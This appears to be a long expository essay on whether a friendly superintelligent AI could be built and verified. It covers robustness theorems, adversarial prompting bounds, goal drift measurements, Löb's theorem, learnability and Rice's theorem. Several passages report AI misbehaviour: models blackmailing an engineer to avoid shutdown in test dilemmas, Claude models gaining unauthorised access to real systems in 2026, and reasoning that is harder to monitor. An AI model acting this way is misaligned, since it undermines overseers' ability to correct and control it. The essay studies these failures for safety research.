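A network may need to be much larger if it must give robust answers on new inputs as well as on its training examples. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) requires the right answer at every point within a certain distance of each input. It shows that this can take an exponentially large network even when a very simple rule classifies the original inputs.

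Suppose pebbles lie two metres apart along a line, each one centimetre to the left or right of it. The rule "left or right of the line" classifies all of them. But a robust classifier must give the same answer after a pebble moves by up to half a metre, which can carry it across the line. The simple rule then fails, and the classifier has to store which side each pebble started on.

With $d$ numbers per input, the pebbles form a grid with $K^{d-1}$ points, where $K$ is the number of points along each side. The classifier needs an arbitrary left-or-right answer for nearly every point, so it has to contain something like a lookup table. If the grid spacing is $s$, Li and colleagues prove that a network with fewer than about

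$$s^{-(d-1)/6}$$

parameters will make robust errors on at least a fixed share of the inputs in some such arrangement. For a spacing of 0.1 and 85 input numbers, this is 10¹⁴ parameters, at the edge of feasible size. A rule with 86 parameters classifies the pebbles if nobody moves them. Robustness on $N$ training examples alone takes only about $Nd$ parameters, so a network can pass every robustness test on its training data and fail on new cases.

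Real inputs usually vary in fewer independent ways than they have dimensions. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in only about ten independent ways. Li and colleagues show that when inputs vary in $k$ ways, the required size grows exponentially with $k$ instead of $d$, and that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

The theorem would limit a friendly policy if the situations it faced varied in many independent ways and the right decision in one situation gave no hint about the right decision in similar ones. Nobody has measured $k$ for the situations a superintelligent system would face, but moral decisions don't look like arbitrary tables. Whether to evacuate a village below a cracked dam depends on a few facts, and the same reasoning works for other villages. People have finite brains and still recognise a threat despite bad spelling or an unfamiliar accent, although con artists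 succeed often enough to show that human judgement isn't robust to everything.

A policy can also avoid close decisions by asking someone or doing nothing, so that most of its mistakes are asking or holding back when it didn't need to. With the pebbles, it would have to ask every time, because they all lie close to the line. The method is useful only if most real decisions lie further from the line than the pebbles do.

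### Behaviour that is rare but not impossible

Average error is also a poor guide to how a model will behave when someone is searching for inputs that make it misbehave. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. The paper proves that if the bad component's weight, α, is above zero, some input makes the whole model behave almost as badly as that component, even if training has reduced α to almost nothing.

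This happens because the text acts like evidence in Bayesian reasoning. Text that the bad component is more likely to produce shifts the odds towards that component. If each sentence multiplied the odds by ten, six sentences would bring a component with a weight of one in a million to about even odds. Making that weight a thousand times smaller would add only three sentences. Placing an instruction to behave well before the conversation increases the amount of text required but doesn't remove the problem.

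A softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, but that alone doesn't make the theorem apply to every transformer. The theorem also assumes that the bad component keeps behaving badly whatever the input, and that its text stays distinguishable from the good component's as the text gets longer. Suppose a policy takes a harmful action with a probability of one in a billion after every possible history. No input can make the action more likely, and the theorem doesn't apply because the policy has no persistent bad component.

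Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions on Meta's 2023 Llama 2 models. They used a copy trained to show undesirable behaviour as a stand-in for the bad component, and the original model shifted towards it much as the theory predicts. They leave open how well a mixture describes real models. Their result is a reason to remove bad behaviour instead of making it rare, but it doesn't show that every network of feasible size contains such a component.

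### How a planner finds the errors in its evaluation

A system that searches for good plans can find the inputs on which its own evaluation is most wrong, even without an attacker. In Armstrong's design, the planner picks the plan with the highest evaluation score. A plan can score high because it is good or because the evaluation overrates it, and the search selects for both.

Suppose the evaluation is accurate except for one plan in a million, which gets an enormous score by mistake. A test on 1,000 random plans would miss the fault 99.9% of the time, and a planner that considers 1,000 plans per decision would also rarely encounter one of these plans. But a planner that considers ten million would find about ten of them and carry one out. The fault would then affect nearly every decision, so it becomes more dangerous as the planner searches more plans.

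This is why the fragility of human values matters. An evaluation that leaves out the dislike of boredom would still rank most everyday plans sensibly, but a powerful planner might find that endless repetition scores highest.

One remedy is to limit the search. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of ordinary plans instead of taking the very best one. This makes any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it would be if the system picked from all ordinary plans, so a fault that affects one ordinary plan in a million would affect at most one decision in 10,000. The system also gives up most of the benefit of exceptional plans, which is a serious drawback for a policy that is supposed to be superintelligent.

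Another remedy is to lower the score of any plan whose evaluation is uncertain, or to send the plan to a person. This works if the system can estimate its uncertainty accurately, but an evaluation can be wrong even when the estimated uncertainty is low. These problems don't rule out a feasible network whose evaluation is reliable on every plan its planner can reach, but an evaluation that is good enough for a weak planner may not be good enough for a strong one.

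### Errors in long chains

Long reasoning gives a system many chances to go wrong. If each step fails with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of completing $T$ steps without an error is

$$(1-e)^T$$

| Error rate per step | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | less than 10⁻⁴³⁶⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | less than 10⁻⁴³⁴ |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
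| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula in 2023 to argue that models that write one token at a time cannot be reliable over long texts. The formula gives the chance of success only if every mistake ruins the result and cannot be corrected. That condition did not hold for OpenAI's agents, which could discard failed attempts while working towards their Navier–Stokes proof.

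The mathematician John von Neumann addressed the same problem in computers in his 1956 paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Suppose a part gives the wrong output 1% of the time. If three copies work independently and the machine takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about one time in 3,400. The part that counts the votes can fail too, so von Neumann's design carried each signal on a bundle of wires and repeatedly corrected the bundle toward its majority value. If the parts are reliable enough and fail independently, large enough bundles can make a computation of any length as reliable as desired.

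Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, the million-move puzzle on which reasoning models had failed, and gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The software repeated each call until one answer had appeared $k$ more times than any other.

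If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The model made an error on roughly 1 in 1,000 moves. Without voting, its chance of completing every move correctly at that rate would be less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes raises the chance to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a trillion moves would need a lead of five.

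The system solved the puzzle without error. One move took 18 rounds of voting, which shows that some positions were much harder for the model than others. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which two calls were both wrong, the kind of failure that voting handles worst.

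### Why keeping a value is harder than solving a puzzle

Correction is easy in the puzzle because each step has exactly one right move, and the strategy and current position are enough to determine it. A negotiation has no position that contains everything needed to judge a remark, because whether the remark is misleading may depend on something said two weeks earlier or on what the other person already believes.

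Voting also works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of the right decision to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2%. Voting can correct occasional slips by individual copies, but copies of one network share the same weights. If training has given the network a mistaken value, the copies will tend to make the same mistake, and voting won't correct it.

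In other ways, a value is easier to keep. It can survive a mistake, as when a person makes a tactless remark and apologises, whereas one illegal move ruins the puzzle. The software can also store the original goal and give the model an exact copy at every step, as Meyerson and colleagues did with the strategy, so the wording need not change even after a million copies. But the network may interpret the same words differently as the rest of its history grows.

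### Measurements of goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from an assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having models manage a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, the instructions placed before all other text, they told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then showed the model news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal but did not order it to change.

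The drift score compares investments with and without this pressure. If a model puts 80% of its budget into suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. With a simple instruction to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A stronger instruction to pursue only that goal reduced drift significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Arike and colleagues found that models became more likely to continue patterns from their earlier behaviour as the text grew longer.

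In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation for 30 steps. Newer models did much better, with almost no drift in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had other models take over. Several that had resisted the original pressure continued GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Across the stock-trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal.

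Some models recognised the goal and invested new money correctly, but kept shares that the goal required them to sell. A model can therefore give the right answer about its goal and still fail to act on it fully.

A model that sticks to its goal doesn't necessarily have good values, so low goal drift is reassuring only if the goal is good. In another of Menon and colleagues' simulations, the model ran the queue in an emergency room and had to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients died, and the model received messages that favoured treating people by severity, both of which put pressure on it to change. Switching to treatment by severity was scored as drift, though many people would call it an improvement.

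Values from training may be more stable than instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models and found that the agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. Violations tended to become more common as the context grew.

Some failures are sudden. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly related to how full the context window was. A fixed error rate per step doesn't describe such runs well, because one bad stretch changes the inputs to all later steps.

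Gradual drift is difficult to correct because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it emerges from actions that each look plausible at the time. A supervisor who checks one action at a time may approve all of them. Measured drift differs greatly between models, which suggests that it depends heavily on how developers train and prompt them, so the measurements don't show a limit on transformers in general.

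### The Löbian obstacle

A system that can change itself also has to decide whether to trust its successor. Häggström's argument about paperclips gives the system a reason to keep its goal, but wanting to keep a goal doesn't guarantee that a more intelligent successor will share it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve further ones in turn. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in some logical system $T$ that the action is safe. It considers building a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same logic. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, since a more capable successor will think of things that it can't. It would like to reason as follows:

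1. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The second step is the problem. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If □P means "P is provable in $T$", then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

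So if $T$ could prove step 2 for every action, it could prove that every action is safe, and the agent would approve any action, including one that would blow up the building.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $S$ that means "if $S$ is provable, then P". Suppose $S$ is provable. Then $T$ can prove both $S$ and the fact that $S$ is provable, which together give P, so P is provable. If $T$ can also prove that P is true if it is provable, P follows. So if $S$ is provable, then P, which is what $S$ means. $S$ is therefore provable, and $T$ proves P.

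### Partial ways round it

An agent can trust a successor with a weaker logic. For example, ordinary arithmetic becomes stronger if one adds the assumption that its proofs are reliable. An agent that starts with 100 layers of such assumptions could approve a successor with 99, which could approve one with 98, and so on. But the logic weakens with each generation until no layers remain.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the sequence of successors forever without the logic falling below a chosen strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to their paper, suggests letting the successor think but not act. The original agent would examine each conclusion separately instead of giving the successor general permission to act. For a system that rewrites its own program, this could mean protecting the part that chooses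 actions from being rewritten.

Changing the logic also helps. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something, and Löb's theorem doesn't follow in their logic. Trusting a successor without any reason creates a different problem, the procrastination paradox. An agent that has to press a button at some point never does if each day it trusts its future self to press it later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that results about trust between an agent and its future self cover only limited kinds of decision-making, such as aiming for a good enough outcome.

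Agents that reason with probabilities avoid Löb's theorem, since they don't need to prove that a successor is safe. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the simplest one, an agent chooses its whole policy in advance. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

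Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they must also assume that its decisions don't undermine each other. The result also allows the agent to be indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is.

### Checking improvements

Software often uses an automatic test to decide whether to accept an update. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such test can always finish and, for every possible program, accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

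The proof builds a program that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the test is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

A test that runs each proposed program for a limited time, and considers a limited number of proposals, can find changes that improve the test score, but these may not be real improvements. The planner's problem can then recur over several generations of updates. Moser and colleagues construct a series in which every update raises the test score and lowers true performance. For example, if a test covers only the first 1,000 steps, each new version might perform slightly better during those steps and worse afterwards.

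Agents can also lose good behaviour without anyone designing a trap. *SEABench* (2026) studies agents that update themselves from experience and warns that they may drift by optimising for success on the current task or adapting too broadly to user feedback. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that safety training may be too shallow to survive such updates and that agents may trust their past experience too much. Even if each update had a 99% chance of preserving an agent's values, they would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 updates.

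None of these theorems limits which policies a transformer can represent. Löb's theorem concerns what an agent can prove about its successor, and a successor can have good values even if nobody can prove it. Moser and colleagues' theorem allows a test that never accepts a bad update if it also rejects some good ones, and the simplest such test rejects every update. A network could represent a policy that never changes its own weights and makes exact copies of itself when it needs help. An ordinary computer could check within hours that two copies of K3 are identical. The copies would have the same faults as the original, and the policy could not make improvements that required new weights. It could still learn through its context and tools, so it could remain superintelligent if it was already superintelligent.

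## Whether such a network could be found or recognised

A transformer may be able to represent a function but almost never learn it. Parity is the best-studied example. Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer computes parity for every input length, but ordinary training did not produce their solution.

### Why parity is hard to learn

If each setting of the weights is a point in a landscape, and the height at that point is the network's error on the training examples, then training moves downhill in small steps. It therefore easily finds wide valleys and tends to miss narrow holes.

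Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that transformers that compute parity on long inputs lie in very narrow minima of the loss. This is because parity is highly sensitive. A function's sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For $n$ bits, it is $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt{n}$ for majority, and 1 for "what is the first bit?"

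Attention takes averages, so flipping one of 1,000 bits may change a number inside the network by only about 0.001. For parity, that difference has to reverse the answer. Layer normalization can magnify the difference because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of the vector's numbers. If those numbers differ by only about 0.001, the division makes the differences a thousand times larger. But this works only if the weights make the numbers almost equal apart from the difference caused by the flipped bit. If a slight change to the weights spreads the numbers out by 0.1, the division magnifies differences only tenfold, and flipping a bit changes the result by 0.01 instead of 1.

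Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers any transformer $T$ that answers +1 or −1 and is much wider than it is deep. Let θ be its weights and Δ a random change to them of some tiny size. For long enough inputs $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\big] \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{n}$$

For parity, the right-hand side is 1, the same error as a network that always answers 0. Any change to the weights, however small, therefore makes the network useless on average once inputs are long enough. For majority, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the theorem implies no such problem.

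The theorem concerns transformers with bidirectional attention in the limit of very long inputs. In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, networks that had learned parity became steadily more fragile as the length increased, while those that had learned majority or the first bit were far less fragile, and their fragility hardly changed with length. Amiri and colleagues identify other functions whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length, including multiplication and finding a median.

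When several functions fit the training examples, transformers also tend to learn ones that are less sensitive to changes in the input. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on part of the table of a random function of 10 bits and had them fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals. This tendency may help with learning values, because although one word such as "not" can reverse the right response to a request, few requests contain a thousand words that would each reverse it.

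Written reasoning removes the difficulty for parity. If the network writes the parity of the bits so far, each new token depends only on the previous result and one more bit. Hahn and Rofin found that networks trained this way were still robust to small weight changes at about 300 bits.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder version, in which the answer is the parity of $k$ of the $d$ input bits and the network has to discover which ones. If 32 of 64 bits are relevant, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets.

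If training shows the network only the final answers, the network gets almost no guidance about which set is correct. On random inputs, the parities of two different sets are uncorrelated, so the average direction in which training should move the weights is nearly the same whichever set is correct. The part that depends on the correct set is so small that minor errors in the calculation can hide it. Kim and Suzuki proved that under worst-case errors of this kind, training can need exponentially many steps if it has exponentially many examples. A program that compares the examples with each other can still find the set in about $d^3$ steps by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations.

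The task becomes easy if the examples include intermediate results. Kim and Suzuki combined the relevant bits in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on. For the first result, the network only has to find the right pair among 2,016. If bits are written as +1 and −1, the product of the right pair matches the result in every example, while the product of a wrong pair matches it about half the time. With 100,000 examples, the right pair is unmistakable. Kim and Suzuki proved that a single weight update is then enough, if training supplies the correct earlier results at each step.

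In experiments with 64 bits, a one-layer transformer trained only on final answers never did better than a constant guess. A network that generated its own intermediate results, and was graded on each of them, improved on the steps but still failed on the answer, because early mistakes spoiled later steps. Training succeeded when the correct earlier results were supplied, or when a filter blocked later steps until the network had learned the earlier ones. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that a transformer trained with supplied steps also learns ordinary parity, where every bit counts.

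Researchers could supply these steps because they already knew how to compute parity. Nobody knows the correct intermediate steps of a policy that outperforms people at everything, so the network has to learn many of them from rewards for results.

### Reasoning about longer problems

A superintelligent policy would also have to handle problems longer than any it saw in training. The simulations of Turing machines show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on short computations would find weights that work for long ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, found that requiring a transformer to generalise to longer problems can cancel the extra power it gains from chain of thought.

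Kraus and colleagues used C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count tokens and compare the counts. Earlier work had proved that an idealised learner, which picks a simple network that fits all its examples, will generalise to longer inputs on any task that a C-RASP program can perform. They proved that C-RASP programs can solve only problems in TC0, even when they write a chain of thought. On a problem outside TC0, the idealised learner still fails on some longer inputs, however long its training examples get. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the learner fails in this way on the five-cup problem, although a network with a few layers and hand-set weights can solve it by writing out a chain of thought.

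The result holds for a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position. Two operations in the simulation of a Turing machine cause the trouble:

- The network has to find a particular tape cell, but practice with 30 cells doesn't teach it to find the 50th.
- It has to find the latest of several entries about the same cell, which counting can't do because counts ignore order.

Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem with signposts, tokens that give each cell a unique name. Each training example takes its names from a random starting point in a long list, so training covers all the names even though every example is short. They solve the second problem by recording changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts with "a" and the log contains "a to b", "b to a" and "a to b". The cell has switched to "b" twice and away from it once, so it now contains "b". The network can compute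 this by counting, whatever the order of the entries.

With both changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine for any length, with a chain only a constant factor longer than the computation. But the vocabulary has to grow with the input. Kraus and colleagues calculate that a context of $N$ tokens needs $N/2$ signposts. For Kimi K3, that would be about 524,000 new tokens, more than three times its present vocabulary.

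They tested the idea on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on inputs of up to 30 symbols. On parity, networks that recorded changes still worked at 60 symbols, while those with an ordinary chain failed. On the five-cup problem, signposts extended the range to about 50 symbols, and recording changes improved the results further. Signposts in the prompt also helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

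These experiments only double the length, and ordinary training may not behave like the idealised learner. Software can also avoid very long inputs by having the model write summaries, as in Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiments. The theorem is therefore a reason to pay attention to the format of a model's reasoning, but doesn't show that training can never produce long, reliable reasoning.

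### Whether learning from human data is intractable

A more sweeping argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, who claim to prove that no feasible method can learn human-like intelligence from data. In their problem, a learner receives examples of situations $s$ and human behaviours, drawn from a distribution $D$. It has to find a program $A$ of limited length that satisfies

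$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon$$

where $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains those that are suitable in situation $s$, and ε is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are suitable, random choice succeeds 1% of the time and the program has to do slightly better.

The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved NP-hard in 2022. In this problem, either some short, efficient program predicts the data perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. A learner that met van Rooij and colleagues' standard could tell these two cases apart, because it would beat chance only in the first. If a conjecture close to P ≠ NP is true, no feasible learner can do this for every distribution.

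Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof uses $D$ in two senses. The informal argument is about human behaviour, while the proof requires a learner that succeeds on any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of those distributions are as unpredictable as a good cipher. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain recognisable objects. A learner could therefore succeed on human data even if it failed on ciphers.

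The same proof would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, although programs have done this well since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular instance of SAT hard because SAT as a whole is hard. SAT is 3-SAT without the limit of three variables per condition, and its instances with only two variables per condition are easy.

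Repairing the proof would require defining human behaviour mathematically and showing that this particular distribution is hard to learn, even though some kinds of network suit some kinds of data. One possible repair would appeal to people's ability to carry out complicated algorithms. But people usually need pen and paper to do so, and learning may become much easier if the data include their notes. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof because van Rooij and colleagues never show that human data are among the hard cases. He doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible.

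Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue for impossibility on different grounds in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that human behaviour comes from complex systems that no mathematical model can capture, and that contaminated training data and badly designed tests inflate AI scores. Contamination can't explain a correct proof of a previously unsolved problem, so the mathematics results of 2026 are much stronger evidence than the scores Landgrebe and Smith criticise.

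### Whether training finds friendly values

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he is pessimistic about finding one with present methods, when nobody could learn from a fatal mistake. He argues that selecting a system for good results doesn't give it the goal of producing those results. For example, evolution selected people for having surviving descendants, but many people use contraception.

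He also points out that developers train systems in situations where failure is survivable, but need the resulting values to hold where it isn't. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls an input dangerous if the AI could successfully go rogue on receiving it. Developers can't safely test a model on such inputs, so good behaviour has to carry over from safe ones, as in length generalisation but with much higher stakes.

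Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the opposite in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Developers can read and adjust every connection in a network, which neither evolution nor parents can do with a brain. Human moral judgements also appear throughout the training data, so a model should learn them early, before it is capable enough to be dangerous. However, training corrects only behaviour that affects the score, and many settings of the weights give the same answers on the training examples but different answers elsewhere.

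Experiments at Anthropic show that the choice of examples matters a great deal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested models in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then gave it various kinds of additional training:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
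|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with good ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. But they worked as well as 28 times as much data about dilemmas like those in the test, and led to better behaviour in a broader audit. The quality of the examples was crucial. Misbehaviour was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

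Documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In one experiment, a large set of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. However, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests they hadn't fully adopted the character.

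Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, is less encouraging, reporting in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since some of their training also failed to carry over. Together, the findings suggest that training can produce good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but that developers can't yet reliably predict when it will.

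Incidents in the summer of 2026 support that caution. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests that ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

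AI systems may speed up the search for better training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the agents could measure their success on benchmarks, and Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

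In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger says that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He would probably choose the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human, but he remains very worried about later systems.

### Rice's theorem

If training did find a friendly superintelligent policy, people would still have to recognise it. Rice's theorem rules out a completely general test. The theorem applies to properties of what programs do, rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

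Suppose a test could always tell whether a program will ever send a harmful command. Take any program M and any input, and write a new program that does the following:

1. It runs M on that input without letting M send anything.
2. If M finishes, it sends a harmful command.

The new program is harmful if and only if M finishes. The test would therefore show whether a given program finishes on a given input, which is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it, so the test can't exist.

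Rice's theorem allows proofs that particular programs are safe. A program that prints "hello" and stops, for example, is obviously harmless. A test can also be correct whenever it gives a verdict, as long as it answers "don't know" for some programs.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude that developers should build systems that are safe by design instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. Developers would start from parts with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, if every part outputs a number between 0 and 1, the average of their outputs also lies between 0 and 1.

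One of their designs adds a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output. The system replaces any rejected output with one that the judge is known to accept. If the network and the judge always finish running, the combined system can never produce an output that the judge rejects.

A forward pass always finishes, but an agent that runs the network in a loop might not. Melo and colleagues would therefore make the system stop after a limited number of steps. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they suggest about 32 possible final states, few enough for experts to examine each one. They acknowledge that stopping makes it possible in principle to check whether a system is aligned, but doesn't make it aligned.

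The judge is also the hardest part to build. It would have to be right about every output that a superintelligent network might produce, which is the same problem as giving a strong planner a reliable evaluation. A judge that checks outputs one at a time can miss a plan whose steps all look harmless. No one knows of a property that amounts to friendliness and is preserved when a network's layers are combined, in the way that averaging numbers between 0 and 1 always gives a number between 0 and 1.

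### One fixed network

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single transformer with fixed weights and a limited context. Such a network has finitely many possible inputs, so a computer could in principle run it on each one and apply the judge to every output. But there are $2^L$ possible inputs of $L$ bits, which is far too many to try for K3's full context.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves a limit for finite machines too, but the result concerns finite hardware of all possible sizes taken together, so it doesn't rule out a proof about one particular network.

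There is probably no fast way to check every network for harmful outputs. A network can contain any circuit, so the problem of deciding whether some input triggers a harmful output includes 3-SAT as a special case. If P ≠ NP, no method can solve it in polynomial time for every network. A particular network may still have a short proof that it never produces a given output. For example, if the software deletes the token "launch" from the vocabulary, one line proves that the model will never write that token. The model could still spell the word with other tokens, so this proof does little to show that it is safe.

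Running the network in a loop doesn't change this as long as the context is the system's only memory and the software always picks the most likely token. The system must then either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. If it can store unlimited data in outside files, it can act as a Turing machine, and the limits on general tests apply again.

### Testing and looking inside

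Developers test a sample of situations, and training can make a test less informative. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on dilemmas similar to those in their test, the score improved but the results of separate audits did not. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought the models had become safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prefer training examples that differ from the tests.

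Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, but that is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers therefore try to examine the computation itself. Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. According to Lindsey, it now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from complete explanations.

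Finding a fault this way is much easier than showing that there are none. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the dilemmas Kutasov and colleagues gave it, but they write that their audits can't rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.
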